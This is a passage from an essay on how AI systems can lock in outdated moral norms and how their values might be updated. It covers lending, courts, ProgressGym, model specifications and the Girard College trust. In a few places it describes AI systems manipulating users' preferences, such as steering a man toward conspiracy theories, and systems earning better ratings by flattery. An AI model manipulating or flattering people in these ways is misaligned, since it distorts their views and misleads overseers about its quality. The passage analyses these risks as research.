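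Kenward and Sinclair rely on a minimal principle to avoid having to settle all of ethics. They count a change in values as progress if the resulting behaviour makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is the change in values that they think the environmental crisis requires.

Kenward and Sinclair argue against encoding consensus. They cite evidence that people prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own, which gives companies a reason to build such machines. Users may then leave moral decisions to the machines. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to non-religious Jews asking rabbis to decide medical dilemmas, and to accidents caused by over-reliance on autopilots. Approval from a machine might also give people an excuse to behave worse elsewhere, since studies of "ethical" shopping suggest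 that a small good deed can make people feel entitled to do so.

Kenward and Sinclair cite research on "do-gooder derogation", the tendency to belittle people who seem to claim the moral high ground, as a reason against encoding progressive values in machines. People also discount opinions from groups they don't belong to, and an argument from a distrusted group can even strengthen the opposite view. Kenward and Sinclair expect machines to provoke both reactions. They add that machines can't use many of the methods that made social movements persuasive, such as personal sacrifice. They also question the legitimacy of engineers imposing a small group's outlook by encoding progressive values, when engineers who encode consensus can at least claim some democratic support.

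Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's reactions to other people. Kenward and Sinclair say they know of no research on do-gooder derogation towards machines, and that there was little direct evidence about moral machines in general. The experiments by Glickman and Sharot fit their first claim, since people picked up a network's bias. But participants also deferred to the network more than to other people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people discount machines as outsiders. The experiment by Costello and others is also hard to reconcile with the second claim, because a chatbot changed people's minds about conspiracy theories, and Kenward and Sinclair had ranked giving reasons among the least effective methods of persuasion. None of these experiments tested moral advice to give something up, which people seem most likely to resist.

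The two claims are also in tension, because the first holds only if people trust machines and the second only if they don't. Both could be true if people trust only machines that agree with them. Even then, a machine slightly more progressive than its users might change their views without losing their trust, and Kenward and Sinclair grant that progressive machines may sometimes help. The evidence that progressive machines would backfire is therefore weak. The legitimacy objection is stronger because it applies even if the machine persuades everyone.

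Kenward and Sinclair suggest building decision aids that don't compute moral values. This wouldn't prevent the aids from copying norms from past decisions. The bank's model had no representation of values, so by their definition it wasn't a moral machine, but it still refused single women.

### Copying conclusions or copying criticism

Both options in Kenward and Sinclair's dilemma give the machine a set of moral conclusions. But people also learn from one another how to revise their conclusions by asking for reasons, pointing out inconsistencies and listening to complaints. A machine that copied this practice wouldn't have to keep the conclusions it started with.

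A record of decisions usually doesn't show how to criticise them. De Abreu Duarte's *AI, Hume and a guillotine* explains this with David Hume's point that claims about what is the case don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. In the paper's example, a model trained on past PhD applications learns that successful candidates had high grades and were white. That is accurate about who got in, but it doesn't settle whether a university should keep choosing people that way. If the model simply makes the next selection, nobody has to ask that question.

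Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* illustrates the difference between conclusions and criticism. You can telephone Archimedes, but the device transmits how you arrived at your words instead of the words themselves. If you recommend votes for women because your culture approves of them, he hears a recommendation for something his own culture approves of, such as rule by a virtuous tyrant. If you construct a philosophical argument for equality with the conclusion fixed in advance, he hears an equally careful argument for the privileges of wealthy male landowners. He hears doubt about his culture's views only if you genuinely doubt those of your own.

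A chatbot trained to give the accepted answers of 2026 is like the first caller. The same training in 1930 would have produced a chatbot that gave the accepted answers of 1930, and the vintage model talkie gives some idea of what those answers might have been. Adding reasons to the training examples doesn't necessarily help, because a developer in 1930 could have written reasons for the norms of 1930.

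One commenter on the essay objects that the telephone makes no sense, since there is no unique way to match a modern line of thought to an ancient one. That is a fair criticism, but we don't need the telephone to ask whether this way of forming moral views would have helped someone who started with bad ones. Doubt alone isn't enough, because people have also doubted good norms. It has to lead to some check, such as finding out whether wives really do stop working, or listening to the people who were refused a loan.

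### How judges revise what they follow

Courts that follow precedent combine copying with criticism. Judges decide a new case as earlier courts decided similar ones, but they can distinguish an earlier case by finding a relevant difference, and a court with enough authority can overrule it. Crootof describes how the common law, which judges build up through their rulings, develops as judges draw new analogies and then revise the rules, while younger judges replace those who retire.

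School segregation in the United States shows how this can work, although the cases concerned the Constitution rather than common law. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed racially separate railway carriages as long as they were equal. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950), the Court kept that rule but ordered the University of Texas law school to admit a Black applicant, because the separate law school offered to him was inferior in its teaching, library and reputation. Four years later, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it rejected segregation in public schools. A model trained only on which side won would have learned from *Plessy* that segregation was lawful, whereas the judges in *Sweatt* used the reasoning in *Plessy* to reach a different result.

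Crootof fears that AI in the courts will preserve old rulings and weaken the means of revising them. Crootof uses the term "technological-legal lock-in" for what happens when putting rules and procedures into software makes them harder to change. One reason is that software hides choices that a judge would have to explain. In an experiment Crootof cites, groups of programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, and programs written to follow its intent issued 1.5. A driver who gets a ticket can't see that somebody chose between these readings.

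Keeping a human judge in charge may not be enough to prevent lock-in. Overrides are meant for unusual cases, but after a norm changes, the software gives outdated answers in ordinary cases, and judges may come to see those answers as normal. Judges may also get out of practice at deciding for themselves, or fear criticism if they disagree with the software. People don't always defer, though. Judges in Kentucky often ignored the risk score.

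Barnett and Ormerod warn that the common law could also develop more slowly if people use AI to decide whether to sue, because fewer civil cases may come to trial. If a tool predicts from past rulings that a claim will fail, it can discourage a lawsuit that might have changed the rule. As with refused loans, there would then be no record to show that the prediction was wrong.

Crootof doubted in 2019 that software could handle analogies and value judgements as judges do. Language models can now write competent legal arguments, including arguments for distinguishing a precedent, but it is less clear when a model trained on past rulings would use such an argument to depart from them.

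### What a model can learn from dissent

Legal records also contain dissents. John Marshall Harlan dissented from the seven-judge majority in *Plessy*, arguing that the Constitution is colour-blind. The Court's own records thus contained the case against segregation 58 years before *Brown*. Language models learn from dissents as well as rulings, and from abolitionists and suffragists as well as their opponents.

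A model that imitated the eight votes in *Plessy* and always gave the likeliest answer would never vote with Harlan, the lone dissenter. It could write a convincing dissent on request, but reading one would not change its vote.

Text can also show people changing their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Kumar and Campbell call moral consistency reasoning, in which people revise a judgement after noticing that it conflicts with others they hold. Kumar and Campbell think this was crucial to the success of gay rights. A model could learn to reason this way and apply it to norms that few people question. Some of the models that Jotautaitė and colleagues tested objected to killing cats but often accepted killing pigs. If a model noticed this without prompting, looked for a relevant difference between the two cases and changed its answer if it found none, it would be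 doing more than repeating other people's dissent.

Other parts of the practice are harder to learn from text. Anthony Appiah argues that many people believed the slave trade and Chinese footbinding were wrong long before they ended, and that feelings of honour and shame finally moved people to act. Elizabeth Anderson thinks powerful people are often blind to arguments against their own position until protest forces them to reconsider. A language model can describe a protest, but it can't be the person the bank turned away, so it depends on people to complain and on someone to include their complaints in what it learns from.

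Researchers could test for the practice by training a model on text from before a norm changed, giving it only the evidence available at the time, and checking whether it rejects the norm. The result would be hard to interpret because later ideas leak into such training data, as they did with talkie, and because researchers who know which norm was abandoned might steer the model towards the answer they expect, like the caller who argues for equality.

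A model that had learned to criticise norms could also reach bad conclusions, and acting on them would raise the legitimacy problem again. Courts deal with this by letting a judge object without deciding the case. Harlan's dissent did not change the result in 1896, but later lawyers and judges could use it. An AI system could also report its objection to a norm while continuing to apply it, though anyone harmed by the norm would have to wait for people to respond.

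## Ways to update a system's values

To update a system that has copied an outdated norm, developers can refit it on recent decisions, forecast where norms are heading, rewrite the principles they train it on, or let it reason about ethics for itself.

| Method | What triggers an update | Who decides on the new norm | How people would notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting on recent decisions | A set date, or a drop in accuracy | The people whose decisions are in the records, and whoever selects the records | The model disagrees with new human decisions |
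| Forecasting from history | Data from a new period | Whoever chooses the history and the formula | Norms later turn out differently |
| Revising written principles | The author sees a reason to revise | The author, sometimes with public input | Readers object to the text, or testers find behaviour that conflicts with it |
| Letting the model reason | A new case or argument | The model, unless people have to approve | People find a flaw in the argument |

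### Refitting and expiry dates

To refit a model, the developer collects newer records, removes older ones or gives them less weight, and trains the model again. The weights determine how quickly the model adopts a new norm. Suppose a retailer refits its agent every year, and its refund clerks suddenly start accepting late returns from bereaved customers. If the last ten years of records count equally, the old refusals outnumber the new acceptances for almost five years, and an agent that always takes the likelier action keeps refusing. If each year's records count half as much as the next year's, the new decisions have about half the total weight after one year and three quarters after two.

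Updating a model quickly makes it less reliable, because it learns from fewer cases. If clerks accept 30% of a certain kind of return, an estimate from 1,000 cases is typically off by about 1.4 percentage points, and an estimate from 50 cases by about 6.5. Bereaved customers are rare, so the retailer might have only a few dozen recent cases involving them.

People's recent answers may also change without any change in their norms. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six cases came up twice in every session, and on average people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, more often when the case was hard.

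Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's choices. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, the models' error rate was up to 16 points higher than for stable people, and it usually grew over time. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone don't show which happened, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and two weeks is too short to show how norms change over decades. But a developer who refits a model on the latest answers faces the same uncertainty about why the answers changed.

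The recent decisions also have to come from people. Once the agent handles every refund, the newest records are its own decisions, and refitting on them teaches it the norm it already has. The retailer could have clerks decide a random 5% of cases without seeing the agent's answer. Their decisions would provide new labels, and growing disagreement with the agent's decisions would show that the agent was out of date.

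A model can be given an expiry date, so that it goes out of service on a set day unless a named person renews it, as with the sunset clauses that Williams recommends for laws. If there is no expiry date, an old model can stay in use without anyone deciding to keep it, which is one way a risk score can go ten or fifteen years without an update. However, renewal can become a formality, and a reviewer who checks only accuracy can miss an outdated norm, since a model can predict prejudiced officers' decisions very accurately. In a better review, people would see which applicants the model refuses most often and say whether they still want that.

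Even with good records and strict expiry dates, refitting can only follow moral change. If the bank had refitted its model every year from 1965, the model would have started approving single women only after the officers did. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that updates faster holds its user back less, but its picture of the user never changes before the user does.

Newer models don't necessarily express a wider range of values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured the values that successive language models express and found that they became more concentrated in all three model families it examined, most clearly from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Post-training also moved the models' values in different directions, so developers can still redirect them. But as models' values become more alike, there is less disagreement among them that might reveal a shared mistake.

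### Forecasting norms from history

*ProgressGym* tests whether an AI system could move beyond the norms of its time by learning how norms have changed. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting models stand in for the people of each century.

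To measure a model's values, the researchers ask it 5,104 questions and summarise the answers as 19 numbers, such as how strongly it favours loyalty or avoids deception. They compare two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists of numbers have the same proportions. An AI system then moves through the centuries in order, with three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of each century's model when that century arrives.
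- **Predict:** get as close as possible to the values of later centuries, using only preferences collected so far.
- **Coevolve:** help a simulated population keep up with history while also influencing it. At each step, the researchers train the population's model on the next century's answers and on the AI system's answers.

The last task is meant to reproduce value lock-in, because an AI system with old values will hold the population back.

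The simplest method is plain following, which retrains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolation first forecasts the preferences of a later century and trains the system on the forecast. First-order extrapolation draws a straight line through the last two observations, and second-order extrapolation draws a parabola through the last three. (One formula in *ProgressGym* defines the order differently, but this version fits the theorem in its appendix.)

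The table applies these methods to an invented series, the percentage of people who think a lender should count a wife's full pay.

| Last three observations | Plain following | First-order, one period ahead | Second-order, one period ahead | Second-order, two periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 110 |
| 20, 50, 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

In the first row, support rose by 10 points and then by 20. The straight line adds another 20. The parabola continues the growth in the increases, so it adds 30 and then 40, which takes support above 100%. In the second row, support is still rising but more slowly, as it might when most people have already been persuaded. The parabola extends the slowdown into a decline.

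*ProgressGym* applies this arithmetic to pairs of answers. A pair scores +1 if a century's model prefers the first answer and −1 if it prefers the second. The size of a forecast sets how many copies of the pair go into the training data, up to five. Suppose a norm changed once and then stayed the same, giving scores of −1, +1, +1. Second-order extrapolation forecasts −1 for the next century and −5 for the one after. Because the new norm had settled, the method would train the system heavily on the old one.

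The researchers combined each method with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They usually tried two variants, one that built on the previous century's system and one that started afresh. The table gives the better score.

| Task and full marks | Training | Plain following | First-order | Second-order |
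|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, 8 | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow, 8 | DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict, 45 | RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict, 45 | DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve, 45 | RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Coevolve, 45 | DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

First-order extrapolation never ranked first, although it beat plain following in two of the RLHF comparisons. With DPO, plain following did best even on the prediction task, which was designed to reward forecasting. Second-order extrapolation did better with RLHF, but this may have little to do with foresight. Repeated retraining sometimes damaged a model so badly that it stopped following instructions, and those rounds scored zero on the follow and predict tasks. The researchers attribute part of second-order extrapolation's advantage to the fact that it avoided such breakdowns. They call the results exploratory,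 and the published scores have no margins of error, so a gap of 0.4 points out of 45 means little.

The historical models are also poor substitutes for historical people, because Llama 3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of modern text. When prompted about God and the King, the large 13th-century model produced an answer that called God the ultimate ruler but added that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. The researchers had also used another modern model to clean up the old texts and translate them into modern English. Training a model only on old text, as was done for the one Yakura and colleagues used, avoids the first problem.

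The researchers acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reproduce historical trends. On some groups of questions, including those about moral foundations, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. The researchers suggest that basic morality may have been stable, but the models may instead have kept Llama's modern values. If the models barely differ between centuries, a system that never updated its values might also score well, and the results include no such system for comparison.

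A bigger problem is that the prediction and coevolution tasks treat later values as better. Systems score well for matching the values of later centuries, whatever those values are, even though the researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. A system that correctly forecast the spread of preventive detention in American bail law would score well, even if the older standard was right. The researchers also point out that extrapolation can strengthen existing ideas but can't easily produce new ones, which they think have driven much moral progress. In Nagel's example, extrapolating from feudal opinions would not produce the modern argument for freedom of religion.

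Later research has also studied how alignment could adapt over time, often without forecasting. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, places *ProgressGym* among methods that treat alignment as something that changes. In another of these methods, Klassen and others judge a system by how well it satisfies different parties over a whole course of action instead of at each step. A system could then make up later for favouring one group earlier, but the method doesn't forecast what the groups will come to value.

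### Revising written principles

Some developers write down how a model should behave and train it to follow that description. A written principle can depart from past decisions immediately. The bank could have written "count a wife's full pay" in 1965, even though its records contained no example of anyone doing so.

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to treat moral questions with the humility they would bring to unsolved factual ones. The company expects that parts of the document may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect", and plans to revise them. It also asks Claude to keep a strong preference for conventional behaviour, even if its reasoning leads to an unusual conclusion. Claude may therefore argue for a new norm before Anthropic adopts it, but should not normally act on it alone.

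OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the introduction to an earlier version, quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI promised that the document would be "continuously updated" from feedback and experience with users. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need sound judgement for cases their instructions don't cover, but must still respect what people intend and accept their oversight.

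This approach gives people's intentions more weight than the model's own moral views. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also added a default of following relevant social norms. This default lets the model's behaviour change with society without anyone rewriting the Spec. But it has the same limit as refitting. A system that followed the social norm in mortgage lending in 1965 would have discounted a wife's pay.

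Changes to a system's values are easy to see when the values are written down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions line by line and judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Outsiders can't compare two versions of a refitted model this way, because its norms are spread over billions of numbers.

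Revising a written statement of a model's values doesn't change the model until the developer trains it on the revision. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. The training method also matters, since Kutasov and colleagues got better results from examples that explained Anthropic's principles than from examples that only showed good behaviour.

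Companies still decide what these documents contain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users give instructions.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But voting gives every opinion the same weight, including opinions that voters would drop if they knew more.

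Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), tries to record which values people consider wiser. It has three main steps:

1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI system should answer a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion. It keeps asking until it gets past slogans to what the participant thinks deserves attention, then summarises this as a value.
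2. Other participants read a story about someone who moves from one value to another and judge whether that person has become wiser.
3. Software combines these judgements into a graph, with arrows from each value to those that people considered wiser in that situation.

Suppose one person wants the chatbot to tell a girl to obey her parents, and another wants it to help her find an adult she can trust. If many participants, including some who started with the first value, see the second as a wiser version of what they cared about, the graph gets a strong arrow from the first value to the second. A simple vote would record only how many people held each view.

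A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had labelled those people experts.

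This partly solves *ProgressGym*'s problem with direction, because the arrows depend on people's judgements of wisdom rather than on dates. But the figures measure satisfaction with the process, not whether the chosen values are wiser or how a model trained on them would behave. Participants can also share a blind spot. If a lender had run the process among its officers in 1965, many of them might have seen caution about working wives as the wiser value. The process would have worked better if working wives had also taken part, since they would have known how the rule harmed them.

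### Letting models reason about ethics

A model that could find moral mistakes by itself wouldn't need to wait for people to change their decisions or principles. To train such a model, developers need a way to reward good moral reasoning without already knowing the right answers. They could reward good arguments, assuming that a model that argues well will also judge well.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this assumption at Google DeepMind. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded the ones it chose. To reduce the effect of order,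 the model judged each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the model's choice changed.

The model's preferences between arguments were reasonable. For arguments written by people, they matched those of human raters in 78.5% of the pairs where the model had a stable preference. Training made its answers more forceful, with more "must" and "should" and fewer explanations starting with "because". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested its moral judgement on new material.

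| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is vague or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts a user's questionable framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgement didn't improve. It also more often accepted the user's description of a situation. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict starts from whatever the user has said because that is easiest. For example, if a loan officer asks how to explain to a couple that the wife's income is unreliable, such a model might give firm, well-written advice without asking whether the income is unreliable.

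The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once. All versions judged their own answers, so the results don't show whether a separate judge would have helped. Matching a fable to its usual moral depends on reading comprehension as well as ethics. Giving the same verdict when two options swap places is a very limited kind of consistency. The moral consistency reasoning that Kumar and Campbell describe compares different cases, such as killing cats and killing pigs, and the training didn't reward that. The study gives a good reason to distrust polished arguments as evidence of moral judgement, but it doesn't show that models can't learn to criticise norms.

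In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) rewarded a broader kind of consistency. A program gave each of about 2,000 moral claims a provisional label of true or false. It then changed labels one at a time, looking for a set in which the language model could predict each label from the others and no two labels contradicted each other. The program used no human labels. For all four models tested, the final labels matched human judgements on at least 81% of one set of everyday moral claims. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels, and sometimes better.

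The method also reduced bias. In a test of whether models affirm the same human rights for 213 groups of people, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with about 10% for ordinary chatbots. This suggests that a model can contain better norms than its usual answers show.

But the everyday claims came from the judgements used to train Delphi, so a high score means agreement with recent crowd workers. A model that gave the right answer where they were mistaken would score lower for it. A set of beliefs can also be consistent and wrong. The half-pay rule fitted well with the beliefs that wives would soon stop working and that men should support their families. If the program searched for the most coherent labels in a model trained on text from 1930, it might well find a more coherent version of the norms of 1930.

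### Manipulation and backsliding

Many people will object that if a system's values can change, someone can corrupt them. A government could rewrite the system's principles, an organised group could flood it with feedback, or a society in a panic could teach it to accept cruelty. On this view, it is safer to choose decent values now and make them permanent.

The risk of manipulation grows with the speed of updating. One year of manipulated records has a tenth of the weight if ten years of records count equally, but the latest year has about half if each year counts half as much as the next. Extrapolation increases the risk further. Raising the latest observation by 10 points raises a first-order forecast for the next period by 20 points and a second-order one by 30, and it raises a second-order forecast two periods ahead by 60. A model that learned permanently from its conversations would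 be exposed to every persuasive user, and the model in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment became easier to lead as it became more decisive.

A policy of keeping a system's values fixed wouldn't remove the risk of tampering, because whoever controls the model can usually still retrain it. A bank with no procedure for updating its lending model can still change the model without anyone outside the bank knowing. A public procedure makes tampering harder if it specifies who may propose a change, who has to approve it and how long the waiting period is. And if the fixed values include a mistake nobody has noticed, a system that can't change will keep making it.

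The procedure for changing norms can be stricter for some than for others. A retailer could let a manager change the return period in an afternoon, but require a long public review before its agent may treat customers differently by race. The Thirteenth Amendment similarly makes the abolition of slavery harder to reverse than an ordinary law would.

Developers can also show what an update changes before it takes effect, by running the old and new versions on a fixed set of past cases and publishing every verdict that differs. Suppose a new refund agent changes its answer in 40 of 1,000 saved cases, and 35 of those are new refusals to people who write in a second language. A reviewer would probably notice that pattern, even if average accuracy had gone up. Keeping the old version lets developers undo the change.

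This comparison can't show the reviewer whether a change is an improvement. Keswani and colleagues had the same difficulty with the kidney choices they studied, and asking for reasons is as useful here as it was there. If the clerks say they became stricter because fraud had risen, the retailer can check whether it had. The retailer has no reason to pass the change on to its agent if the clerks became stricter because they were tired or had been threatened.

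## What a system that acts for decades should be aligned to

An agent that runs for decades can outlast the norms of the people who set it up, so its designers must choose an alignment target, meaning what its behaviour should match. They could choose the founder's instructions, the wishes of the people it serves, or something more abstract, such as what people would want if they knew more. Lawyers have argued over a similar choice for centuries, because trustees can also keep carrying out a dead person's wishes. A trust in Philadelphia is a good test of the main proposals.

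### Stephen Girard's school

Stephen Girard, a merchant and banker, was the richest man in America when he died in December 1831, according to Girard College, the school he founded. In a will dated February 1830, he left most of his fortune in trust to the city of Philadelphia, mainly to run a boarding school for "poor white male orphans" admitted between the ages of six and ten. He also prescribed plain food, banned clergy from the premises and limited leases on his land to five years. If the city knowingly broke his conditions, much of the money would go to the state. The school opened in 1848.

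In 1954 two Black boys who met all the other conditions applied, and the city board that ran the school refused them. Pennsylvania's courts upheld the refusal. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, holding that the board was a state agency and that its refusal violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Philadelphia's Orphans' Court, which supervises trusts, responded by replacing the board with thirteen private citizens, who kept the school white.

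Civil rights activists picketed the school's wall for seven and a half months in 1965, and a second lawsuit followed. A federal appeals court ruled against the new trustees in McLaughlin (1968), *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown Opinion*. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to ExplorePAHistory, though Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Girard College* credits the ruling to the Supreme Court itself. The first non-white pupils arrived in September 1968. A judge approved the city's request to admit girls in 1982, according to Education Week's *3 Phila. Girls Seek Admission to Elite School for Boys* (1982), and girls arrived in 1984, according to the school.

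### How courts change a charitable trust

The main doctrine for altering a charity's purpose is cy près, old French for "as near as possible". *Constitutional Law* (1957), a comment in a law journal, gives three conditions for using it. There must be a valid charitable trust, its original terms must have become impossible or impractical to carry out, and the founder must have had a charitable aim broad enough to cover the new use. For example, if a fund exists to treat a disease that has died out, a court might let it treat a related one.

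Simpson (2016), in *Estate of S. Girard, Trust for Girard College*, quotes the current Pennsylvania statute, which requires that a trust's purpose have become "unlawful, impracticable or wasteful" before a court can change it. A separate rule, administrative deviation, lets a court change a management detail, such as how trustees invest, if the trust can't survive otherwise.

Neither rule covers a purpose that is merely wrong. The applicants in the 1950s asked the courts to delete the word "white" from the will under cy près. In *Girard Will Case*, Stern (1956) refused for Pennsylvania's Supreme Court, because trustees had followed the will's literal terms for over a century and still had more qualified white applicants than places. The law journal's comment favored the deletion, arguing that Girard's general wish to educate the poor was broad enough to allow it. The school eventually opened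 to nonwhite applicants because excluding them was unconstitutional, not through cy près.

The same strictness later protected the pupils. In 2013 the trustees asked to suspend boarding and close the high school grades. The school's main fund had shrunk from $333 million in 2007 to under $200 million in 2011, and they predicted it would run out within 25 years. By mid-2014 the fund had recovered to $262 million. The courts refused the request because Girard had promised pupils a home until their mid-teens and the income still covered it, but they left the trustees free to ask again.

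### The founder's decisions and the pupils' wishes

Suppose an AI agent had run the trust from the start, choosing pupils, hiring teachers and managing the money. If its target were Girard's recorded decisions, it would have excluded Black children for as long as nobody overrode the will. Its admissions records would have contained no evidence of how Black pupils might do, which is another case of the selective labels problem.

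The best defence of this target is that people give money, or hand over power, only if they can rely on their terms being followed. Stern quotes an older ruling that "a man's prejudices are a part of his liberty", and argues that if a court enforces only the bequests it likes, nobody's bequest is safe. Girard's relatives challenged his will before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Vidal et al. v. Girard's Executors* (1844), and if they had won, the school that was later integrated would not have existed.

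A founder's decisions also don't cover every situation that arises later. Girard expected boys to leave the school to become apprentices, but by the end of the nineteenth century apprenticeships were no longer a practical route into work, and the school began training boys itself. An agent faithful to his decisions would have had to guess what he would have wanted instead.

An agent could follow the present preferences of the people it serves, who know things about the school that a man who died in 1831 could not and who have to live with the results. But the target then depends on whom the agent counts. Asking only pupils and their families in 1954 would have left out everyone the rule excluded, whereas asking everyone in Philadelphia would have included the largely Black neighbourhood around the school and the city government, which petitioned for the boys' admission. Even those already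 inside the school community may not have been united, since some alumni supported integration.

Present preferences also leave out people who don't exist yet. Today's families might reasonably prefer better teaching now to a larger fund in 2050. Girard forbade the trustees to spend capital on running costs. An agent that followed the preferences of each year's families might have spent the capital within a generation.

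### Preferences that the agent can change

A school changes what its pupils and their parents want, so an agent running one partly creates the preferences it later consults. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, each action can change a person's state of mind, written θ, and each state of mind has its own reward function, which scores the agent's actions. When the best course of action differs between these reward functions, designers have to decide which one to use.

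Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. To see how the answers differ, suppose the Girard agent plans for ten years and counts only the families of current pupils. At first, these families would score a year of mixed admissions at −100 and a year of exclusion at 0. After one mixed year, they would score each further mixed year at +100. Without that experience, their views would change anyway after five years.

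| Target | Whose scores count | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The families' views at the start | Excludes for all ten years |
| Real-time reward | Their views in each year | Admits at once (−100, then nine gains of 100) |
| Final reward | Their views at the end, looking back | Admits at once |
| Natural shifts | The views they would have held without the agent's influence | Admits from year six |
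| Constrained real-time reward | Their views in each year, but the agent may not alter them | Admits from year six |
| Myopic reward | This year's views, ignoring later years | Admits from year six |
| Privileged reward | Whichever view the designer thinks correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every view, and each must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Excludes for all ten years |

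Real-time and final reward look best here, since an agent optimizing either would open the school immediately. But Carroll and colleagues apply the same scores to a case where an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who dislikes this at first (−100) but enjoys it once he believes them (+100 each time). Converting him is worthwhile under real-time reward if the system plans at least three steps ahead, and under final reward even if it plans only one. An agent can't tell from numbers like these whether it is educating people or manipulating them.

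The cautious targets instead risk keeping people's values fixed. An agent that uses initial reward will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he was one when it learned his preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and warn that periodic retraining may not end it, because Bob would ask for the same things again. ParetoUD permits only changes that nobody would regret in any state of mind, so it often permits none. It also needs a definition of inaction. For an agent that has chosen a school's pupils for a century, inaction could mean choosing them as before or not running the school.

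The natural-shifts target is a reasonable compromise for a single family with a single assistant, because researchers might be able to estimate how similar people's views develop without one. But it gives up any chance that the agent could help people improve their views sooner. And once everyone uses such assistants, there may be nobody left without one to base the estimate on.

Current training methods resemble several of these targets. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems to real-time reward, because these systems collect clicks as they run. They compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, so a system can get better ratings by flattering them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight targets either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. They remain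 fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to avoid relying on a person's values at any one moment. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise his proposal, someone whose values change should act on a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Old commitments still count but don't settle the decision alone, and the person has a reason not to do things their later self will hate.

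A trust isn't one person, but we can treat Girard, the city of 1954 and the city of the future as its successive selves. Suppose they score opening the school at −10, +2 and +10. With equal weights the average is about +0.7, so the agent opens it. If Girard gets half the weight because it was his money, and the others get a quarter each, the average is −2 and the school stays closed. A person may owe something to their own earlier plans, but it is less clear why a Black child in 1954 should have owed anything to Girard's.

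The future score is also a forecast, and the agent can influence whether it comes true. If the agent keeps the school white and teaches pupils that this is proper, its future selves may give opening the school a score much lower than +10. Giving the future more weight then makes the problem worse.

### What people would want if they knew more

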